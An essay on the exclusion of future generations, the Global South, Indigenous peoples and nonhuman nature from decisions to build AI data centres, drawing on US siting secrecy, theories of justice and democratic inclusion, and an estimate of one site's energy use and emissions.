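# The exclusion of future generations, the Global South and nonhuman nature from decisions to build AI

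## Who decides to build large AI systems, and who is left out

Large AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on many thousands of specialised computer chips. Companies house the chips in data centres, which need electricity around the clock and, in many designs, water for cooling. The largest, called hyperscale data centres, often draw hundreds of megawatts each. The chips contain metals and minerals mined in many countries, and power plants that burn fossil fuel to supply the data centres emit greenhouse gases. Many of the people who live with these effects are neither customers of AI companies nor voters in the places that host the data centres.

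Several bodies each make part of the decision to build a large AI system. A company sets a computing budget, a developer picks a site, utilities agree to supply power and water, public bodies issue permits, and governments set policies that attract or speed up the project. The decision-makers and the people they must legally hear from differ at each step. The rules also vary by country, and the best-documented cases come from the United States.

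### From the computing budget to the permit

A company first decides how much to spend on chips and data centres. Executives propose the sum and the board of directors approves it. US corporate law makes directors answerable to the company and its shareholders, but does not oblige them to hear from the neighbours of a future site or anyone further off. Outsiders see the spending in the quarterly accounts as a total, usually without the sites' locations. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of data-centre litigation by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that worldwide spending on data centres could reach $7 trillion by 2030.

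The company, or a developer that will lease it the building, then looks for land. Developers typically approach a town's economic development office while they are still comparing places, according to Stacie McDonald, a communications consultant to the industry quoted in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). At this stage they commonly ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the officials to reveal what the developer tells them. Buying land from a willing seller requires no public hearing, and neighbours may not recognise the buyer's name. In Arkansas, a firm called Willowbend Capital filed permit applications on behalf of Google, whose name did not appear in the public filings (Quartz, 2026).

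A large data centre and the local electric utility often negotiate a special price for power outside the proceedings in which regulators set everyone else's rates. Peskoe and Martin (2025) explain in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that the state's public utility commission generally has to approve the contract. Consumer advocates and other parties can apply to join the case, but they may not see much of the contract because utilities ask commissions to keep it confidential, which Peskoe and Martin say limits scrutiny. S&P Global (2025) reported that the two Harvard researchers identified 40 commission proceedings and found that regulators frequently approved special contracts "in short and conclusory orders".

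It can be just as hard to find out how much water a data center will use. In September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply a 312-acre site that Google had bought in Botetourt County. When a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, asked for the contracts, the authority redacted the volume of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

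The law most clearly obliges officials to listen at the permit stage. A county board or city council that rezones farmland for a data centre normally has to publish notice, make the proposed ordinance available and hold a hearing. State agencies issue air and water permits. Many states also require an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's effects that officials publish for comment before they decide on a permit. Courts enforce these duties. Arnold & Porter recount that a Virginia court threw out three data-centre rezonings because the county had advertised ordinances that residents could not yet inspect and had left them too little time to respond. The Minnesota Court of Appeals sent a project back to a city that had decided, without adequate support, to skip a full environmental study.

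Permits come late in the planning of a data centre. Route Fifty (2025) reported that city officials in Farmington, Minnesota, said nothing in public about a planned hyperscale campus until the developer presented its application at a council meeting. The city administrator answered that the application materials were public and that the city had not yet approved any data centre. That reply is fair in that residents could still object before a vote, but by then the developer had chosen the site.

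Government policy shapes all of these steps. A president can sign an executive order without consulting anyone, and Executive Order 14318 directed federal agencies to write new exclusions for data centres from the National Environmental Policy Act, the federal law that requires environmental review. Agencies that change their regulations must publish a draft and take comments. In one such draft, the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed dropping the public-notice requirement for permits covering smaller new sources of air pollution, which would reduce the public's part in later decisions.

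### How often the talks are secret

To find out how common non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, and the student Viktor Newby sent freedom-of-information requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. Of 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data-centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. The agreements that the team found around Fredericksburg often covered the development's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name, as Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. Because the count is of localities, it doesn't show what share of projects went through in secret.

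Journalists have found the same practice elsewhere. NBC News, in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states and found that local officials had signed NDAs for most of them. In Louisiana, records requests turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, though some were for projects other than data centres. These figures cover only the United States and are not national rates, but they show that secrecy is ordinary practice rather than the quirk of a few developers.

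One Louisiana project shows what the practice does to the order of events. Applied Digital, a developer from Dallas, is building a $3.6 billion campus near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people, which will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Members of the state's economic development agency sign NDAs with the developer |
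| January 2026 | Members of the local development board that negotiates the deal sign theirs |
| 23 April 2026 | The board approves the deal in a public meeting, with little discussion |
| May 2026 | The state announces the project |
| June 2026 | Residents question officials and the company at a town hall |

The announcement came seventeen months after the first nondisclosure agreements, and the town hall came after the approval. Officials said at the meeting that an outside study had found negligible environmental effects, then acknowledged that they would not release it. An environmental impact assessment is meant to prevent this kind of secrecy, because residents cannot contest a study that only people in the talks can read.

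Officials and developers have reasons for the secrecy, and some of them are good. A publicly traded company's plan for a new campus can move its share price, so an NDA keeps town officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Applied Digital's chief executive gave this as the company's main reason. Companies also want to hide their plans from competitors. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs bring more people into the talks, because companies speak more freely to officials who have signed. Type Investigations (2026) found that Meta required everyone negotiating over Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana, to sign the company's own NDA.

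These reasons justify keeping some facts secret for some time, but they do not explain why residents should learn of the water demand or the tax break only after the vote. West Feliciana Parish, the Louisiana equivalent of a county, is hosting a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs because its president, Kenny Havard, refused to use them. The parish posted the power and water agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. Other developers might not accept such terms, but this example weakens Bourgeois's claim that without NDAs the agency's work "just doesn't happen".

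Companies' use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments came under pressure during 2026. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using them. In August, Pennsylvania's governor banned agencies under the governor's control from using NDAs for data-centre projects. Representative Jamie Raskin opened an inquiry into their use by Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle on 30 September, as House Judiciary Committee Democrats announced in *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026). Within days, Amazon said it no longer used them. OpenAI followed on 5 November, with an exception for security information and trade secrets, and promised to publish construction plans and noise projections before building starts, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026).

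The pledges do not always bind a company's partners and contractors. Saxena notes that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still involves two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A promise to publish before construction is also weaker than a promise to publish before the vote. Pima County, Arizona, has a better rule. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, all such agreements there expire 90 days before a county body votes, and full disclosure follows.

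On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one of them (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Residents whom secrecy shut out of the talks can therefore sometimes still influence the decision, provided that they live where there is a ballot measure and can vote on it.

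### The four excluded groups

Future generations are people not yet born who will live with the effects of present decisions. If a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre, for example, the plant may run for decades, and much of its carbon dioxide will stay in the air long after the servers have been scrapped. Future generations cannot attend a hearing, sign a petition or vote in a referendum, and planning law generally appoints nobody to represent them.

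The Global South, also called the majority world, means the mostly lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some communities there host data centres or the mines that supply them, and they deal with a project after a foreign company has set the budget. Others host neither, and AI's environmental footprint affects them only through climate change. Voters in an Ohio town can keep a data centre out, but a farmer in Mozambique has no vote on the Ohio site or its budget.

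Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in a territory before colonisation or before the present state was formed, and they keep their own institutions and ties to the land. Many can vote, but voting gives them little protection because they are a small minority of the electorate. In the United States, the duty to consult tribal governments applies mainly to federal actions, such as issuing a federal permit, so a project on private land that needs only state and local approval may never trigger it. Where the duty does apply, the federal government must ask for tribes' views and consider them, but it need not obtain their agreement, and consultation often begins after the developer has chosen a site. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a stricter standard that requires the affected people to agree before the decision is made.

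Nonhuman nature covers animals, plants and ecosystems, which usually lack legal standing, the right to bring a case to court. The US Clean Air Act allows "any person" to sue over a violation, and its definition of a person includes individuals, companies, associations and governments, but not rivers, forests or species. In Boyce, beekeeper Foster Hensel, whose hives are a few miles from the construction site, can complain that the project may change the local environment, but his bees have no separate claim.

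The fact that these groups have no say does not settle whether they should have one. In *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear how far nonhumans, future generations and people across borders should take part in decisions, and how much weight their voices should have. They also argue that environmental damage does not by itself make an AI system wrong to build, just as exhaust fumes do not make all driving wrong.

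### Three kinds of justice

Van Uffelen and colleagues sort the complaints using a division from the philosopher David Schlosberg, who found three different grievances in citizen movements in the United States.

Distributive justice is fairness in who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. For example, Peskoe and Martin argue that when a utility sells power to a data centre for less than the cost of serving it, households that cannot choose another supplier cover the shortfall. They admit that attributing costs to a single customer is imprecise, so the size of the transfer is hard to establish. Philosophers also disagree about what a fair share would be. John Rawls accepted inequality only where it leaves the worst-off as well off as possible, while Harry Frankfurt accepted it as long as everyone has enough.

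Procedural justice is fairness in how people make a decision and who takes part. The Virginia county that advertised ordinances nobody could read failed to provide it, whatever the merits of the data centres. Shannon McManus, a resident of Boyce, welcomed the prospect of local jobs (the project should create about 200 permanent ones) but objected to the procedure, saying the information "should have been available before decisions were made". In West Feliciana the procedure was open, but residents still dispute the water use and the tax incentives.

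Recognition means that institutions treat someone as a being whose interests and way of life count. It is the hardest of the three to document because it concerns attitudes and norms more than votes or payments. After the Boyce town hall, Ralph Hennessy, director of the board that had approved the project, described the critics as "a vocal minority that wants to get up and pump their fists". His remark suggests that, although the residents got a meeting, he did not take their objections as reasons. A single remark is weak evidence of an institution's attitudes, but the pattern is familiar. It matters more for groups further removed from the decision, because people who draw up a hearing list will not think to add anyone whose interests they have never counted.

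### Entering through the courts

People who cannot vote on a project can sometimes sue over it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it runs more than 33 gas turbines for its Colossus data centre without the required permits. xAI says the turbines are exempt because they are temporary and mobile. The US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case on national-security grounds, without addressing the clean-air claim. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that if the department succeeds, the federal government could override such suits for reasons unrelated to their merits.

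A more ambitious case challenges the companies' decision to develop the systems at all. On 12 November 2026 four US nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They point to cyberattacks by AI agents and to company leaders' own warnings about the destruction of civilisation.

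Through the suit, outsiders are trying to take part in a decision that boards of directors otherwise make alone. The suit is not based on electricity, water or land, so even a complete victory would not settle who must be heard before a company builds its next data centre. The plaintiffs also had to claim an injury of their own, and they say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

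## Whether everyone affected should have a say

The nonprofits that sued the AI companies in San Francisco had to claim an injury of their own before a judge would hear them. Most of the people and animals affected by a data centre cannot make even such a claim. According to a long-standing idea in political philosophy, they should not need to, because everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Most people find the idea appealing at first, but applying it requires deciding exactly who is affected, which is hard.

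### Seven conditions for building an AI system

Van Uffelen and colleagues have turned the idea into seven conditions that a developer should meet before building a system with a large environmental footprint. They group the conditions under the three kinds of justice and offer them as a first draft for others to improve.

| Kind of justice | Building the system is just if... |
|---|---|
| Distributive | (a) its benefits outweigh its environmental impact |
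| Distributive | (b) it does as much as possible for those who are worst off |
| Distributive | (c) it supports, or at least does not violate, a minimum level of well-being |
| Procedural | (d) all stakeholders have a voice in the decision |
| Procedural | (e) the voices of the most affected groups weigh significantly in the outcome |
| Recognition | (f) the procedure and the system treat all stakeholders as full partners in social life |
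| Recognition | (g) the procedure and the system support people's self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem |

Condition (a) is a simple comparison of benefits and losses. Conditions (b) and (c) are needed because the benefits can exceed the losses overall even when the same people bear all the losses. For example, AI software that balances electricity grids mainly helps the countries that use it, such as the Netherlands and Belgium, while the emissions from running it add to warming that does most harm in the Global South.

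Under condition (d), the stakeholders include other species and future generations as well as living people. Other species and future generations cannot attend a meeting, and neither can most of the living people who bear some burden. Van Uffelen and colleagues therefore let "voice" cover direct, indirect and even hypothetical participation, in which someone works out what an absent party would want. This makes the condition possible to meet, but also easy to fake. On a generous reading, an executive could give someone born in 2100 a hypothetical voice by spending a minute imagining that person's opinions.

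Condition (e) is meant to stop a majority who benefit from AI from outvoting the people who bear its burdens. Supporters of AI may come from privileged groups that are good at making themselves heard, so van Uffelen and colleagues would give marginalised groups more decision-making power than their numbers warrant. They write that the influence of the most vulnerable should be significant and "perhaps decisive". These standards are very different, because a community with decisive influence can stop a project, while significant influence only means that the developer has to answer the community's objections and may have to change the plan.

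Both procedural conditions rest on a claim about recognition. Van Uffelen and colleagues argue that when people decide on an AI system without hearing future generations, people of colour, the majority world or nonhuman nature, they signal that these voices are inferior and do not matter. The insult remains even if the outcome is good. Similarly, a country that offers same-sex couples a legal equivalent of marriage but not marriage itself ranks their relationships lower, even if the couples lose no legal protection.

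The argument needs a further premise, that those excluded had a claim to a say. A town council in Ohio that builds a library without consulting voters in Kansas does not insult them, because they had no such claim. Exclusion demeans only those who should have been consulted, so the signal cannot show by itself whom to consult. Exclusion also affects groups differently. An Indigenous community that learns of a new mine from the newspaper knows that officials passed it over. A heron cannot know this, and van Uffelen and colleagues concede that it makes little sense to speak of an animal's self-image. Excluding the heron instead damages officials' habits of thought, because those who never have to consider it get used to assuming that it has no interests.

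### Clean power, untraceable floods and vague criteria

Van Uffelen and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that data centres could run on wind and solar power, removing much of the environmental problem. They reply that data centres also need water and minerals and produce waste, and that a company which buys the output of a nearby wind farm takes clean power that local communities could have used. They are right about water and minerals, but their point about wind farms holds only if someone would have built the farm anyway. A company that pays for a new farm takes no power from its neighbours. The procedural conditions would also still apply, because even a carbon-free data centre occupies land that other people may have had plans for.

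Nobody can trace a particular flood to the training of a particular AI system, so critics may also object that developers cannot know whom they harm and that governments should simply limit emissions. Van Uffelen and colleagues answer that rough estimates are enough. Researchers have built tools for calculating a system's footprint, and the people most vulnerable to climate change, mining and waste are known to live mostly in the majority world. This is a good answer about whom to listen to, but rough estimates do not show how much more weight one group should have than another. The reply also does not address the suggestion that governments could protect everyone by limiting emissions.

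Van Uffelen and colleagues mostly agree with the complaint that the conditions are too vague to guide anyone. They see the openness as a strength, because they want people to argue about justice instead of following a checklist, and they leave the interpretation of the criteria partly to political negotiation in democracies. This solution is awkward because future people, foreigners and animals have no vote in those democracies, so the groups that most need the conditions would have no part in deciding what they mean.

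### Who counts as affected

Condition (d) rests on the all-affected principle: if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Theorists hope the principle will solve an old puzzle about democracy. Voters cannot decide by vote who gets to vote, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end.

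Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (2021) that the regress is harmless. If a departing monarch sets fair rules for voting and the people then deliberate and vote under them, the decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. Still, there has to be some reason for including some people and not others, or a state could exclude a race or a sex and call itself a democracy.

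The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in the 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that sharing a territory or a history matters because people who do so usually affect one another's interests. Goodin concluded that the interests at stake should define the electorate. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that living close together used to be a good sign that people dealt with one another often, deeply, with some certainty and over a wide range of matters. Globalisation has made it a poor sign, in Goodin's view, and so has removed the reason for confining votes to neighbours.

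If "affected" means only those a decision actually affects, nobody can tell who is entitled to vote until the decision is made. Suppose that a county must put a data centre at either its northern or its southern end, and that the noise will reach only the nearest village. Both villages have an interest in the choice, but on this reading the northern villagers may vote only if the county picks the north, and the southern villagers only if it picks the south. The county would need the result of the vote before it could draw up the electoral roll. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, uses a similar case to explain why Goodin rejects this reading as circular.

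The obvious repair is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the options are themselves a choice, and the county could have offered a third site, kept the land for farming, or spent the tax break on a hospital. Any dollar or hour that goes into one project could have gone into another, so everyone in the world has a possible interest in every decision. Goodin accepts that, in principle, nearly everyone on earth should have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere".

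By the time the public gets a hearing on a data centre, the only choice left is usually whether to approve it, so people who can vote at that stage still have no influence over what is proposed.

Goodin acknowledges that a worldwide vote on everything is impossible and suggests, as a second best, that people harmed by other countries' decisions should receive compensation under international law. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) also argues that even an ideal democracy would need to limit what people may put to a vote, and the 2007 paper gives private life and the internal operations of businesses as examples. A company could argue that its computing budget is an internal operation. That claim is reasonable for a firm buying office laptops, but much less so for one whose budget determines whether a 300-megawatt data centre is built near a town.

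Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. Theorists wanted a rule for drawing boundaries between electorates, but on this reading the principle abolishes them. Aiming for the closest practical approximation does not help either. If the whole world cannot vote on a data centre, a national vote is not better than a local one just because it includes more people.

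A larger electorate can make worse decisions. Goodin believed that extra voters do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on trivial interests, prejudices and mistakes. For example, a million people who want a slightly faster chatbot could outvote a thousand who live beside the turbines that power it.

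Most defenders of the principle therefore narrow it. Lagerspetz's working version covers competent adults whose interests the decision is likely to affect significantly. The chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) instead singles out people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Such tests keep the electorate to a sensible size, but they work badly for climate change. One data centre's emissions barely affect a farmer in Mozambique, but the combined emissions of thousands of data centres, factories and power plants may ruin the farmer's harvest. If officials apply the test to each project separately, the farmer never qualifies for a say. Distant people therefore have a stronger claim to a say over totals, such as a country's emissions limit or a company's yearly computing budget, than over the permit for a single site.

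### Subjects and stakeholders

Some theorists would instead give the vote to everyone who has to obey the law, a view known as the all-subjected principle. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be executed under the law, they should also be able to serve in the legislature. Officials can apply the principle without forecasting a law's effects, since they already know who lives under their authority.

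The weakness of giving a vote only to the people a law binds is that laws also affect others. In Goodin's example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but affects everyone else who fishes the same stock. The principle is also less simple than it looks, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Goodin points out that those foreigners would then be entitled to vote on the laws concerned.

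Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, also tie people's say to their interests, but argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it rather than equal. They measure a stake by how much the options affect someone's chance to flourish, so having a lot of money at risk or feeling strongly about the matter is not enough. Everyone would still get an equal vote when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. But they think equal votes are disrespectful when stakes are unequal, because people with much to lose are then under the control of people who hardly care.

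They also argue that weighting votes by stakes leads to better outcomes. Suppose that a data centre would slightly lower the bills of 20,000 households, raising the well-being of each by one unit, and that its noise would lower the well-being of 1,000 neighbours by fifty units each. If all votes count equally, the project passes by 20,000 to 1,000. If each vote counts for as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, it fails by 50,000 to 20,000, which matches the balance of harm and benefit.

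The idea that people with more at stake should have more votes has been used to favour the rich. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between one and a hundred votes each, depending on how much tax they paid, and that people defended such rules by saying property owners had more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), who support proportional votes, reply in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that wealth need not dominate. In their view, a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life may together have a stronger interest than a billionaire who would lose a large investment.

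That may well be right, but somebody has to make the comparison. Lagerspetz's best argument is that proportional voting works only once everyone agrees on what the issues are, whose interests they affect and how strongly, and how to balance those interests fairly. Politics consists largely of disputes about these things. Some rules might avoid this problem, but they need a separate discussion. In the case of a data centre, the danger is that the developer, who usually has the best information about noise, water and power, would have a strong reason to understate the neighbours' stake.

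### One data centre under three rules

Applied Digital's campus near Boyce, Louisiana, shows how far the three principles come apart. Suppose that the deal had gone to a vote in the surrounding parish:

| Who | All-affected (likely and significant effects) | All-subjected | Proportional to stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near the site | In | In | In, with the largest say |
| Parish residents far from the site | In only if taxes, jobs or bills change noticeably | In | In, with a small say |
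| Applied Digital's investors in other states | In if they stand to gain or lose a lot | Out, though the parish's rules bind the company | In, but only so far as the money changes their lives |
| Workers abroad who mine metals for the chips | In if someone can trace the supply chain | Out | In, with a say that is hard to measure |
| A farmer in Mozambique | Out, because the effect of one site is too small | Out | In, with a minute say |
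| People born in 2080 | Affected, but unable to vote | Out, because they are not yet subject to any law | A stake, but only a proxy could use it |
| Foster Hensel's bees | In only if the principle covers animals | Out | A stake if animals' interests count, but only a proxy could use it |

The all-subjected principle comes closest to present practice, but it excludes nearly everyone van Uffelen and colleagues are concerned about. The other two principles include more of them but require forecasts and measurements that nobody can make with confidence. Under either one, Applied Digital's investors may also have a better claim to a vote than a parish resident who lives twenty miles from the site, which few campaigners for inclusion would welcome.

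These results count against treating inclusion as a matter of votes. Lagerspetz ends by defending a weaker principle, that people whose lives are significantly affected by a decision have at least a presumptive right to be heard. This may mean a right to information and consultation, to complain or sue, or sometimes to demand that the decision-makers reconsider. The weaker principle avoids most of the objections to the stronger one. Hearing too many people does much less harm than letting too many people vote, because an extra witness at a hearing does not cancel out anybody's vote. Officials can also listen to people without knowing exactly how large their stake is.

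But the right to be heard is a modest one. The people of Boyce got a meeting with officials and the company after the board had approved the deal, and a developer could call that a hearing. The right is worth little unless it applies while the decision is still open and decision-makers have to give reasons for rejecting what they hear.

### If the choice changes who is born

The philosopher Derek Parfit found a difficulty for anyone who wants to speak up for distant generations, which is that today's decisions affect who will be born. Each of us exists only because two particular people conceived a child at a particular moment, and big decisions about energy and industry change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. If a country builds dozens of gas plants for its data centres, then after a century or so its population will be different people from those who would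 otherwise have lived there.

A woman born in 2130 into a world made hotter by gas plants built to power AI would never have existed without those plants. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the decision to build them made her worse off, and so hard to say whom it harmed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö claims that we cannot affect people several generations ahead, and concludes that a vote that leaves them out does not violate the all-affected principle.

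The problem does not apply to much of the harm, because that harm falls on people who are already alive. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. A river or forest also keeps its identity whatever happens to the human population. An Indigenous people does too, even though its individual members change. An industrial plant that damages any of these has harmed something that would have existed anyway.

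One reply concerning people in the further future appeals to rights. According to an essay in Philosophy News, people who do not exist yet have no rights today, but they will have them when they are born, and this gives us duties now. If everyone has a right to drinkable water, we can wrong the woman of 2130 by ensuring that she has none, even if she owes her existence to the same decision. The argument fits condition (c), the minimum level of well-being. It helps less if the future is only somewhat poorer than it might have been, because then no one falls below the minimum.

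Parfit's own answer was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if the people who live have worse lives than those who would have lived instead. This seems to me a sound reason for restraint.

It gives less support to the idea that future people should have a say, because the all-affected principle gives a say to particular people with interests to defend, and the far future has no particular people yet. Someone who spoke for the far future would be defending a decent standard of life for whoever is alive then. Lagerspetz therefore treats such representation as one arrangement that might improve decisions, not as a right of the unborn. This leaves open whether any proxy could legitimately represent them.

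### Leaving it to elected governments

Many people would argue that the public already has a say, because governments regulate companies and voters can replace a government whose decisions they dislike. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, and would leave those decisions to existing political institutions. Extra hearings take time, and those who attend may represent only themselves, whereas a legislature can weigh a data centre against schools, hospitals and everything else voters want.

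This argument is strong for citizens of the country that hosts the data centre. But it depends on officials being answerable for what they do, and voters cannot hold a board to account for a deal its members have promised not to discuss. Ending the secrecy would fix that without a new theory of who may vote.

The argument is much weaker for everyone else. The farmer in Mozambique has a government, but it has no part in deciding on a Louisiana permit, and future people and animals don't elect anyone. Lagerspetz, who does not favor giving foreigners a vote, accepts that the United States may have a duty to consider the interests of people abroad whom its decisions affect.

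Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that multinational companies and private standard-setting bodies, as well as governments, play prominent roles in governing AI across borders, which makes it far from certain that the affected public will have a say, even through representatives. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, objects that no democratic body authorised the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, although the company published them. Similarly, a company can report its computing budget in full without giving the public any say in it. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), AI governance without public participation risks being left to unaccountable elites.

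### Regulation instead of a voice

A more serious challenge is that people need protection more than they need a say. Children cannot vote, but labour laws keep them out of factories, and cruelty laws protect dogs. Similarly, a government could charge companies for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If the charge equalled the damage, a company would take the harm to the farmer in Mozambique into account whenever it compared a gas plant with a solar farm. Nobody would have to trace a flood to its cause or guess what the farmer wanted. Van Uffelen and colleagues touch on this view when they discuss untraceable causes, but do not answer it directly.

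The case is a good one for harm that spreads through the atmosphere. A stiff carbon price would do more for the farmer than a seat at the hearing in Boyce, where one foreign voice would change little. But the price will depend on whether officials count damage abroad and how heavily they count damage a century from now. Politicians who answer only to present voters at home have a reason to set it low, so the absent groups' lack of a voice affects the regulation too. Governments can also weaken existing rules, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's plan to drop some public notices shows.

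A price also covers only the harm that someone has thought to measure. In *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Lehuedé (2024) studied activists in areas that suffer from AI's water use, mining and waste. Grassroots and Indigenous groups there objected that these damaged their daily lives and ancestral ways of relating to nature. Lehuedé argues that their ethics can complement top-down, quantitative approaches. An official who had never spoken to them could set a sensible limit on water use and consider the problem solved, without knowing that a particular spring matters to the community more than its volume suggests.

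Money raised by a carbon price goes to the treasury of the country that collects it and does not automatically reach the victims. Goodin proposes compensating them under international law, but states would first have to agree on such a law, and the countries that would pay the most would have the least reason to do so.

### The cost of delay

Hearing everyone takes time, and AI may do a great deal of good in the meantime. *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse* (Vega, 2026) lists better climate forecasts, better management of renewable energy and faster detection of environmental damage among AI's uses, alongside its harms. Van Uffelen and colleagues describe a project in Beijing in which AI predicted where and when air pollution would build up, so that the government could act in advance; particle pollution fell by as much as 20 per cent. If such benefits reach poor countries and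 later generations, a two-year delay in the name of those groups could harm them more than the data centre would. For example, a fair procedure does not help someone who dies of a disease that AI would have found a treatment for a year earlier without the delay.

Pointing to AI's footprint does not answer this objection, which concerns AI's benefits. But the objection assumes what absent people would choose, and those who are alive can speak for themselves. A community may well accept a data centre if it expects flood warnings from AI, but refuse the same one if the computers were going to generate advertisements. Permits seldom distinguish between such uses, because a hyperscale data centre can run many kinds of software and its owner can change the mix at any time. The people who would wait for the benefits are also often not the people who live with the noise, which is why van Uffelen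 and colleagues ask who gains as well as how much.

How much delay a hearing causes depends on when it takes place. In Boyce, sixteen months passed between the first nondisclosure agreements and the board's approval. Officials could have consulted residents during that time without delaying construction. Late consultation delays projects because by then the developer has fixed the design and objectors have to go to court.

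The objection is much stronger against a veto. If every group with a stake could stop a project, almost nothing would get built, including the wind farms and power lines that would reduce AI's emissions. Van Uffelen and colleagues would make the voices of the most vulnerable "perhaps decisive". Anyone who agrees therefore needs to say which groups could stop a project, and for what kinds of harm. A community has a far better claim to a veto if it would lose its water supply than if it would lose a view.

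## Estimating who is affected by an AI data centre

Deciding who deserves a hearing on a data centre, or even a veto, requires knowing roughly what it will do and to whom. An estimate usually starts with electricity, because the carbon dioxide emissions and much of the water use depend on it. The analyst then works out where each effect occurs, how long it lasts and who lives there. A hypothetical 300-megawatt (MW) data centre, the size of the first phase at Boyce, illustrates the method.

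### Electricity and carbon dioxide

The capacity is the most power the data centre can draw at once, cooling included. Suppose that it draws 80 per cent of that on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so it uses

300 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.1 million megawatt-hours, or 2.1 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The hypothetical data centre would use about as much electricity as 200,000 average American homes. Training GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to figures collected in *The Hidden Costs of AI* (Winsta, 2025). The data centre would use that much in less than five and a half hours.

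The data centre's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how the grid generates its power. On a grid that emits 0.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to Britain's recent average, the data centre causes about 210,000 tonnes of emissions a year. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes, slightly more than the US average, it causes 840,000 tonnes.

These averages can mislead because existing wind farms and nuclear plants do not produce more electricity when a new data centre connects to the grid. Operators often run gas plants harder instead. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the higher figure may be more accurate even on a clean grid. The real figure could be lower than both if the owner pays for new wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built.

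The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of global electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The invented data centre would account for half a per cent of the 2024 total. Much of that electricity was not used for AI. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers and what this could mean for artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimated the emissions of AI systems alone at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. The range is wide because companies publish too little data to narrow it.

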